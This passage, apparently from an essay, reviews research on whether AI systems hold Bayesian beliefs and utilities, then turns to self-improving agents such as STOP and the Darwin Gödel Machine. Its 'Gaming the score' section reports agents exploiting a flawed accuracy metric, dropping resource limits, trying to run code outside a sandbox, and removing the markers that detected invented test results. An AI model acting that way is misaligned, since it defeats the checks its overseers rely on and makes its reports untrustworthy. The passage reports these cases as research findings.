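Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour in practice. They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on 14 families of tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten involved prediction. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two sources of reward with unknown payoffs. Each episode of 20 steps used a new task, which the network had to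 infer during the episode. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the optimal Bayesian agent.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They trained one network to translate the recurrent network's states into the Bayesian agent's states, and another to translate in the opposite direction. When the Bayesian agent started from translated states, it reproduced the recurrent network's outputs well. The reverse test is close to an intervention, because it puts a state built from the Bayesian agent's counts into the recurrent network. The outputs did not always match in this test, probably because the Bayesian agent has the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while the recurrent network may have two different ones.

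In control tests on the reward tasks, researchers could translate between the Bayesian agent's states and those of untrained networks about as well as with trained networks. This is a problem for decoding. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, so researchers can recover the counts even though the network has learned nothing.

Training produces Bayesian behaviour only if the score rewards it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) trained the same kind of network with a changed procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk, and agents that acted differently when they lacked knowledge of a situation. An agent that avoids bets because their odds are unknown can violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

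### Small networks and exact answers

Agarwal and colleagues wanted tasks with exact Bayesian answers that no network could memorise. In one, each of 20 inputs has a different one of 20 outputs, and every sequence uses a new random assignment. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain, so a Bayesian reasoner gives each of them a probability of 1/8, which is an entropy of 3 bits. There are more than 10^18 possible assignments. On 2,000 new ones, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions was wrong by 0.003 bits on average. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.)

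Another task used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between states that an observer can't see and produces a symbol at each step, so the observer has to keep revising its estimate of the current state. Agarwal and colleagues compared four types of network on both tasks, with these average errors in bits:

| Type of network | Random assignments | Hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
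| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The LSTM, the type Mikulik and colleagues used, did well when it only had to collect evidence about something fixed, but failed when the hidden state kept changing. None of these designs has a component for probabilities, but some were much better than others at learning to behave as if they had one. The figures also depend on training. Another transformer of about the same size, tuned for hidden Markov models, had an error of 0.000075 bits, rising to 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training.

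Removing any one layer of the transformer for the first task increased its error more than tenfold. This shows that each layer is necessary for the network's accuracy, but not that any layer encodes a probability, since removing a layer that did some other necessary job would also increase the error.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the task harder by leaving the type of rule uncertain. On the numbers 0 to 15, the rule was equally likely to be a shift, which adds the same amount to every input and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one assignment. Any single input-output pair fits some shift, so the probability of a shift stays at 50% after one pair. A second pair that fits the same shift raises it to 15/16, or about 94%, and a third raises it to 99.5%. A small transformer learned this to within 0.12 bits.

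The network failed when each sequence replaced the numbers with new arbitrary symbols and began with a key to their order. Its error was 1.28 bits, and networks up to 112 times as large still failed. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the symbols are, and the network could learn the task if the replacement symbols stayed the same throughout training. Dalal and colleagues traced the failure to combining the key with arithmetic, so a separate component for Bayes' rule would not have solved the problem alone. But the result shows that a learned Bayesian calculation can depend closely on the form of its input. A self-improving system that changed how it recorded its test results could lose the ability to do such a calculation.

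The limit varies by task. When the rule concerned only how the symbols related to one another, such as whether applying it twice led back to the start, the network succeeded even though each sequence used new symbols. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) likewise found that Bayesian inference extended to contexts held out of training.

### Finding beliefs in activations

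In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in a transformer's residual stream. Belief states are probability distributions over the hidden states of the process that generates the input. The residual stream is the list of numbers that the transformer passes from layer to layer for each position in its input.

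One of their examples is a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts without knowing the position gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. The fixed 1 always produces this digit, and the random position produces it half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be its source. The next position is therefore random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it can't have been the fixed 0. It must have been random, and the observer now knows that a 0 comes next. In general, a belief state η changes after a symbol x to

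η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where the entries of T⁽ˣ⁾ are the probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the bottom line the total probability of x.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the symbols of a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted. A linear probe recovered the fractal from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the probe hadn't imposed it.

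They also had to rule out that the activations encoded only predictions of the next symbol. In the example above, a new observer and one who has just seen 1 and then 0 both expect the next digit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but their belief states differ. For a process with many such cases, distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). The transformer had kept information that it needed only for later predictions. No single layer contained all of this information, so the probe worked only on all the layers together.

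Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the transformer used these beliefs to do Bayesian updating. They also cited a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs. Good prediction therefore doesn't require this encoding, even if training tends to produce it.

### Changing the beliefs

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had no special training for this, and most of the processes were new. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states well in every case, with a best R² between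 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions of a sequence to encode the beliefs that would follow from a different sequence, without changing the symbols. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's next prediction shifted to the one the inserted belief implied. It was about as accurate for that belief as the unmodified model's prediction was for the real one. Inserting a random belief did not move predictions towards the same target. Changes in early layers often had no lasting effect, apparently because later layers restored the original information.

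This is good evidence for the mechanism claim about these models and tasks. But any belief state determines a prediction for the next symbol, so the intervention may have worked by changing an encoded prediction rather than the belief behind it. In a further test, Balcells and colleagues changed beliefs without changing the prediction for the next symbol. They could detect the change in later layers but could not establish whether it affected predictions of later symbols. They had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

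The models used their beliefs imperfectly. The final predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of an optimal predictor that remembers only the last three to five symbols, even though its activations contained enough information to do better.

Two other interventions gave contrasting results. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) put alternative beliefs into a transformer that predicted the behaviour of interacting agents. The altered transformer predicted the next symbol of the alternative sequence almost as well as the original predicted the real one. Mixing the two beliefs in various proportions suggested that the transformer had learned how predictions depend on beliefs, rather than just memorising which prediction went with which belief. But when Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, removed a direction that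 tracked uncertainty in one layer of the language model Pythia-410M, the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not worsen in proportion. They concluded that the direction was a good place to read the uncertainty, but that the calculation did not have to pass through it. The information might also have been available elsewhere in the network.

Reading a quantity from a network and changing it can require different directions, even when both succeed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for influencing the output. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence of how a network uses what the probe finds.

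Fitting any of these probes also requires knowing the correct beliefs. Shai's and Balcells's groups knew the process that generated their sequences, so they could calculate the correct belief for each one. A self-improving system could rarely do the same to fit a probe for its own estimate of whether a patch will break it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched language models for belief states without knowing the correct beliefs, but describes its findings as preliminary. A probability that only a specially fitted probe can find may satisfy the mechanism claim, but it doesn't satisfy the architecture claim, because other components have no ready way to read or revise it.

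### Teaching a language model to imitate a Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues published a different method, *Bayesian teaching*, in 2026. They trained language models on a Bayesian program's recommendations without giving the models the program's formula. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including Qiu, later examined what those models had learned.

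The task was to recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each of these four features, and a flight's utility is the weighted sum of its features. The Bayesian program is not given the weights. It starts with a probability distribution over them, updates it after seeing which flight the user preferred, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

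One copy of the language model Gemma-2 9B learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another learned from the user's true choices. On new users, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. So the model learned Bayesian reasoning better from a reasoner's justified recommendations, including the mistakes, than from correct answers, which no reasoner could have known in the early rounds.

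The first model's remaining errors were also more Bayesian. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice. When the second model was wrong, it gave them 48% and 26%. Probes also recovered the program's beliefs more accurately from the first model than from the second. Within each model, though, choices were not more Bayesian when probes recovered the beliefs more accurately.

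Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They only partly succeeded in making the first model act on a particular belief about the user, and no single layer or position accounted for the effect. Transferring the first model's beliefs to the second improved the second model's recommendations, but they remained worse than the first model's. The second model also failed to use information about the user that its activations contained.

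This experiment comes closer than the others discussed here to testing the whole expected-utility calculation, because beliefs and utilities both affect the choice. But the utilities are the user's, and the prompt supplies the flights' features. The recommendation also depends only on the average weight for each feature, because utility is a weighted sum. An assistant that thinks the weight on price is equally likely to be −1 or 0 recommends the same flight as one that is certain it is −0.5. So the network may need a full distribution to learn from new choices, but not to make a recommendation.

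### Where language models fail the tests

A Bayesian should not expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. If 7 of a tool's 8 patches were sound, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the next one will be. That estimate will rise to 9/11 if the next patch is sound and fall to 8/11 if it isn't. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

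Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property on data whose order should not matter. They found violations and concluded that the models' learning from examples in a prompt was not Bayesian. This rules out the claim that language models always follow Bayes' rule when they learn from a prompt. It doesn't contradict the later discovery of belief states, since a model can encode a good approximation of a belief and still predict poorly from it.

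When researchers ask language models to state probabilities in words, the answers often conflict. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked such answers against identities of probability theory and found systematic deviations similar to those in people's judgments. They suggest a Bayesian explanation, in which a reasoner estimates each probability from a few imagined cases and corrects for the small sample, which makes the separate estimates inconsistent with one another. A Bayesian process could therefore have produced the incoherent answers, although the incoherence still makes them less useful.

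Recent models still have this problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models follow the law of total probability. In the patch example, the law requires the chance of passing the test to be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. A model that accepts those four numbers but puts the chance of passing at 85% has contradicted itself. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent. Longer reasoning was not associated with less incoherence, and a model's answer was more likely to be wrong when its incoherence on a question persisted.

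Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to frontier models, which showed the right general pattern but were roughly 55 times less accurate than the small transformer trained for the tasks. They treat this figure as rough because they could see only part of each model's distribution over answers. The near-perfect results from small networks are therefore a poor guide to how reliable a self-improving system's probabilities will be if it uses a general language model to judge its own changes.

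### Planning without a built-in planner

Most strong chess programs combine a network that estimates the value of positions with a search through possible moves. Anian Ruoss and colleagues, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), trained a transformer to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, which uses search. The transformer then played the move it rated highest, without a search algorithm. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer as grandmaster level.

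The network imitated Stockfish imperfectly. In positions with many winning moves, it could also switch between them without finishing the game, because it rated each position afresh and had no plan. A search program would follow one line to checkmate. Training the network on Stockfish's evaluations is compilation in Russell's sense, on a large scale, since Stockfish did most of the looking ahead when it produced the training data. Like other compiled procedures, the network could not adapt to a change in the rules until someone supplied new evaluations.

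A network's moves alone cannot show whether it looks ahead internally. The transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* found a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short played in a famous game. This looks like long-term planning, but the network might have learned to recognise the type of position.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for better evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Their agent was "model-free", meaning that it learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of the puzzle.

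The researchers first used probes to find concepts that a planner would need, and then watched how plans formed in the agent's activations. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. The ability to plan appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time to think.

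A network can therefore learn to plan without a built-in planning module, which counts against requiring one in the design. But Sokoban is deterministic, so the agent has to predict where a box will go without having to weigh, for example, a 5% chance that a push will fail. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that the network calculates expected utility.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked whether language models have values of their own that form a consistent utility function. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), they tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes described in words. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the most informative pairs.

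They then fitted what psychologists call a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome X an average utility μ_X and a variance σ_X², and sets the probability of choosing X over Y at

Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. *Utility Engineering* reports that the choices of more capable models fitted such functions better, and concludes that coherent value systems emerge as capability grows.

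The fit describes behaviour. It is more informative than the fact that some utility function fits any behaviour, because the outcomes are fixed in advance and each outcome's utility has to fit many comparisons. But the method treats the remaining inconsistencies as random variation, which can hide a pattern. Suppose a model always prefers speed to accuracy when it works as a coding assistant and always prefers accuracy when it works as an auditor. If the questions mix both roles equally, the fitted utilities of speed and accuracy will be equal, as though the model were indifferent between them.

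*LLMs Contain Multitudes* makes a related criticism, that deployment context can reshape the preferences, although they survive superficial changes such as different capitalisation or translation into seven languages. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $50 for one item and $30 for another, the person should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The models' answers to such questions fitted no single utility function. These were estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they don't refute a claim about a model's own, but the inconsistency matters for any system that gets its utilities from a language model.

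A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured which consequences a model ranked high or low, then gave it work that would lead to one or the other. Judges who did not know which consequence was attached to the work found it no better when the consequence was one the model preferred. Other cues in the prompt did affect quality, so the test could detect a difference. An expected-utility maximiser would put in more effort when the outcome mattered more to it, if its effort affected the outcome.

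Intervention experiments provide some evidence that language models use an internal measure of preference in direct choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a "preference vector", a direction in a model's activations. Adding the vector where the prompt described one task and subtracting it where the prompt described another controlled which task the model chose. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked best around layer 23, whereas probes for preference generalised best at layer 32. This is another case where what works best for reading a property differs from what works best for influencing it.

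This result supports the mechanism claim for values more directly than any fitted utility function does. But the model was certain to get whichever of the two tasks it chose, so the experiment didn't test whether it combines value with probability. A stronger test would offer one task with certainty and the other with a probability that varied from trial to trial. If the model calculates expected utility, changing a task's value should affect the choice less when the model is less likely to get that task.

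### Whether larger models fail more consistently

Alexander Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), studied coherence through mistakes instead of preferences. They divided a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and defined error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance. Suppose the true chance of breakage is 10%. One model always estimates 20%. Another estimates 0% or 20% at random, with equal chances. Both have an average squared error of 100 square percentage points, but for the first it is all bias, and for the second it is all variance. The first model's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1.

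Consistently pursuing the wrong goal can cause bias, while failures from variance look more like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became less coherent as models reasoned and acted for longer. The effect of model size differed between tasks, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in short questions and still make erratic mistakes in a long task. However, they count against assuming that greater capability alone will make all of a system's behaviour more like that of an expected-utility maximiser.

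A self-improving system needs different remedies for the two kinds of error. If the second model averages ten independent estimates of a patch's chance of breakage, its expected squared error falls from 100 to 10. Averaging doesn't help the first model, whose estimate will still be wrong by 10 percentage points. It will keep rejecting patches that are safer than it estimates until something other than its own judgement corrects the error.

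## Self-improving systems that have been run

The self-improving systems that researchers have run usually evaluate changes by a score on a set of tasks, not by a model's own estimates. People choose the tasks, and a fixed rule determines which changes to keep based on the scores. The probabilities and values may be in the score, the rule, the program that proposes changes, or the minds of the people who set up the system.

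### Eurisko and STOP

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, stored its heuristics (rules of thumb for making discoveries) in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so heuristics could change other heuristics. Each had a numeric "worth" that influenced what the program did next. Like a learned utility in ACT-R, worth did not separate how often a heuristic succeeded from how much its successes mattered. Unlike Soar's learned preferences, it was fully explicit, because the program's rules could read and change it. One heuristic exploited this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, which raised its worth almost to the maximum. Lenat also steered the program, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit after a fleet designed with it won a war-game tournament.

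Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave a self-improving program its utility function as an input. Their "improver" I takes a utility function u, an initial solution s and a language model L, and tries to return a better solution. The first version simply asked the language model for several improved solutions and returned the one with the highest utility. They scored an improver by its average result on a set D of tasks,

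û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)),

where the sum runs over the tasks (u, s) in D. They then gave the improver its own code as the solution to improve and û as the utility function. The output was the next improver, which repeated the process.

Average performance on a puzzle about finding a pattern in noisy strings of bits rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver developed on this puzzle also did better than the first improver on five new tasks, but the gains varied widely. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the first improver, and 22.1% on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6%.

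STOP's utility function is explicit. The improver can run it, and the language model can read its source code. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with a description in English, non-trivial improvements became less frequent. This is some evidence that a readable utility function helps, although the function is just a test score and gives no weight to damage or other side effects.

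The first improver had no explicit probabilities, but the system later wrote some into its own code. After ten rounds, the improver's code contained ε, the probability of trying more unusual changes instead of keeping its normal settings. ε started at 0.1, and the improver adjusted it based on how many improvements each approach had produced. Some other proposals treated the search as a choice between gambles with unknown payoffs. So a system can start without explicit probabilities and develop them because they help it search. ε is a probability of acting, like those in Soar, but the counts used to adjust it are evidence about what works.

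### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with coding benchmarks. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

- *Selection.* The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
- *Diagnosis.* A separate language model reads a record of the parent failing a task and proposes one general improvement.
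- *Self-edit.* The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
- *Testing.* The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, it attempts another 140 if it has solved over 40% and ranks among the top two agents.
- *Storage.* The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

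The probability of selecting agent i as a parent is

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ, where wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ).

Here αᵢ is the share of tasks the agent solved, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can edit code. The sum runs over the agents whose scores are not perfect. An agent that solved 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An agent that solved 30% but has no children gets about 0.119, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it.

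These probabilities determine what the system does and are not beliefs about which agent is better. An agent that solved half of 60 tasks gets the same weight as one with as many children that solved half of 200, although the first score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points and the second about 3.5. Only the testing rules take noise into account. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs, but the system stores the threshold without the reason for it.

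After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always selects the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
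| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the third row still reached 39% on SWE-bench, although the agent that edited the others did not itself improve. Repeated editing by an unchanged agent therefore produced almost two-thirds of the gain, and self-improvement in the strict sense added the rest. The archive made a larger difference. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, so a rule that kept only improvements would have cut it off.

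On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The drop from its 38% on 50 tasks is probably due in part to choosing the best of many noisy scores. Some improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot gained only 1.2 percentage points with the same model.

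This design resembles the LessWrong proposal of mildly smart random search with a benchmark, but without the theorem prover. It shows that a system can improve its own code substantially without a general utility function or explicit beliefs about its changes. That counts against the architecture claim, at least for improvement on this scale. It does not refute the mechanism claim, because a trained language model writes the changes and may compute with probabilities internally. The word "random" also understates how much the language model's programming ability guides the search.

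Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would keep improving in a longer run. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The language model never changed. Yampolskiy gives an older example of diminishing returns, a program that makes other programs faster. It might become 20% faster the first time it is applied to itself, 3% faster the second time, and no faster after a few more rounds.

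### Gaming the score

An explicit measure can be wrong, and a search for high scores tends to exploit its errors. In an early version of STOP, the utility function divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test cases. One generated program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, which produced an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. For example, if 100 predictions are in a column and the 100 answers are in a row, the computer may compare every prediction with every answer. If half of these 10,000 comparisons match, the calculated accuracy is 5,000/100, or 5,000%.

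STOP's improvers also weakened their own restrictions. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote limits on resource use into the improver's instructions, but later versions often left them out as a "simplification". The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility function. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4 for 10,000 improvements to an improver that ran code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. A simple check found that 0.42% of the results tried to run code outside the sandbox. With an explicit warning, the figure was 0.46%, a difference small enough to be chance.

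Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from writing out the results of tests it had never run. To detect these invented results, they marked every real use of a tool and searched the model's text for imitations of the markers. One agent removed the markers and got the maximum score of 2 after only two changes, although the model could still invent results without being detected. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67, so picking the highest-scoring agent would have meant picking the wrong one.

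The agents could not see the detection code while they changed themselves, and Zhang and colleagues report that such tricks were more frequent when the code was visible. These results support hiding part of the utility function from the improver, whereas STOP's results support letting the improver read it. An explicit utility function makes it easier to search for both real improvements and loopholes.

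### Estimating the worth of a lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent with a higher benchmark score can produce worse descendants, contrary to an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its children solve 40% and 42%, while agent B solves 35% and its children solve 45% and 55%. B looks like the better ancestor despite its lower score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by combining the results of its descendants.

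According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey and proposal on systems of this type, the machine represents each lineage's success rate with a Beta distribution and chooses between lineages by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each distribution and expands the lineage with the highest value.

Suppose one lineage has succeeded on 50 of 100 tasks and another on 2 of 5, and that the system started by treating all success rates as equally likely. The average estimates are 50% and 43%, but the second is much more uncertain, so the random value drawn for it will be higher about a third of the time. If the second lineage later reaches 40 successes out of 100, this falls to about 8%. The system therefore tries lineages it has little evidence about and gradually stops choosing them if they do badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine also favours agents with few children, but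 its formula doesn't account for the amount of evidence.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses explicit probabilities to guide self-improvement. Every solved task counts equally, so a lineage's chance of success is also its expected score, and the system needs no separate list of values. It satisfies a narrow version of the mechanism claim. Comparing it with the Darwin Gödel Machine can't isolate the benefit of probabilities, because the two also differ in what they measure.

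*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also describes a theorem about the new measure. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true worth of every lineage could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The hard part for a real system is estimating this worth from a limited number of descendants.

Other recent systems can change more of themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and lets agents edit the procedure that proposes improvements. In the original system, agents can't edit that procedure, the archive or the selection formula. Being able to edit the procedure matters outside coding because an agent that gets better at another task, such as marking essays, doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a problem.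 According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI leaves the coding agent unchanged and instead improves explicit policies for exploring, which it tests on simulations built from earlier searches.

### Deciding whether 56 is better than 50

Suppose a system tests its old and new versions on 100 tasks. The old version solves 50 and the new one 56. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

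√(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.56 × 0.44/100),

or about 7 percentage points. Two equally good versions would produce a lead of 6 points or more for the new one about 20% of the time. If the system started with no view about how large the difference was likely to be, the probability that the new version is worse is also about 20%.

Let G be the gain from switching to a better version and L the loss from switching to a worse one. Switching has a positive expected utility if 0.8G > 0.2L, which means that L must be less than about 4G. A fixed rule can leave out these quantities, but it still gives the right answer only for some of their values:

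| Rule | Decision | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch if the new score is higher | Switch | L = G |
| Switch if the new version is at least 95% likely to be better | Don't switch | L = 19G |

In the original patch example, the gain is 5 and the loss is 60, so L is 12G. The system shouldn't switch, and the 95% rule gives that answer without using the stakes. But if the system can easily restore the old version, L may be only 2G. An expected-utility calculation then favours switching, while the 95% rule still prevents it. The other rule is right in this case and wrong in the first. Stating the stakes therefore changes the 95% rule's decision only when L is below 4G, and the other rule's decision only when L is above 4G.

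Past experience can change the decision too. Suppose the system's records show that the true effects of similar changes average −2 points, with a standard deviation of 3. If these effects and the measurement errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the new change is

(−2/3² + 6/7²) / (1/3² + 1/7²),

or about −0.8 points. The new version scored higher, but the system should expect it to be slightly worse. Such a record isn't far-fetched, since almost half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench lacked basic code-editing ability.

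Results for each of the same 100 tasks might show whether the new version is better. The 7-point standard error fits a case where the new version solves 28 tasks that the old one failed and fails 22 that the old one solved. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do better on at least 28 of these 50 tasks about 24% of the time. But the new version might instead have gained 8 tasks and lost 2. The scores would still be 50 and 56, but the chance of gaining at least 8 of the 10 tasks would be only 5.5% if the versions were equally good. A rule that uses only the two totals would treat both cases the same way.

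The system could also run more tests. If the success rates stayed the same over 400 independent tasks, the standard error would fall to 3.5 points and the probability that the new version is worse would fall to about 4%. Whether the 300 extra tests are worth running depends on G, L and the cost of the tests, so the system can't decide this from a pass mark alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine largely avoids this decision by keeping both versions in an archive. This makes L small, because a bad agent takes up storage and some later search but doesn't replace a good one. That is a sensible reason for a lenient storage rule, but it doesn't apply when someone has to choose one agent for important work.

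### Tests with an error budget

A system that tests many changes will eventually accept a bad one by luck. If it tries 40 useless changes and has a 5% chance of accepting each, it will accept at least one with a probability of about 87%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose limiting the chance of error over the system's whole history. If the total allowance is δ, attempt k gets

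αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ at 5%, the first attempt is allowed an error probability of at most 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are, so if each test is valid, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. This guarantee replaces the Gödel machine's proof, but it covers only the measure that the system tests and does not establish the value of searching longer.

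Later improvements become harder to accept as the error limit tightens over successive attempts. In one calculation, a test with at most 512 observations had a 28.7% chance of detecting a modest improvement at an error limit of 5%, but a 4.6% chance at the limit for the tenth attempt.

Even the first attempt can be expensive. Wu and colleagues describe a simple test that has at least a 90% chance of accepting a true 6-point gain when it compares the versions on about 6,600 tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, so running just the new version on 6,600 would cost about $38,000. More efficient tests use fewer tasks, but a self-improving system may need one after every promising change.

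Wu and colleagues tested the method on settings for a numerical calculation, and they knew each setting's true success rate. A quick screening test with eight comparisons accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, and the final settings solved 75.8% of tasks on average. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs accepted such a change, and the final settings solved 77.7% of tasks on average. But the method needed about nine times as many comparisons as the screening test, and an ordinary test with a 5% error limit for each attempt did as well with slightly fewer comparisons.

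In four simulations with useful, useless and harmful changes, the error budget led to fewer wrongly accepted changes than the ordinary test but worse final results. Nearly all the extra changes wrongly accepted under the ordinary test had no effect, while the error budget rejected more useful ones. The budget treats accepting a harmless change and accepting a disastrous one as equal errors. A calculation with explicit utilities would give the harmless change a loss of about zero, apart from the resources needed to install it, and would therefore accept a higher risk of that mistake.

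Another experiment applied the method to a network that classifies images. The first proposed change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points in a fresh test of 25,000 comparisons, and the system adopted it. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher than the current network during development. In its fresh test, the two networks differed in correctness on 806 comparisons, and the candidate was right in only 401 of them, so the system kept the current network. The procedure worked in both cases, but two attempts are too few to show how it would perform over a long series of changes.

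The guarantee requires a layer that no change can modify, containing the evaluator, the procedure for drawing test data and the record of the error budget. Like Hutter's fixed proof search, this layer limits how far the system can change itself. People also have to choose what the evaluator measures, and the error budget does not protect against a bad choice.

### The laboratories' own loop

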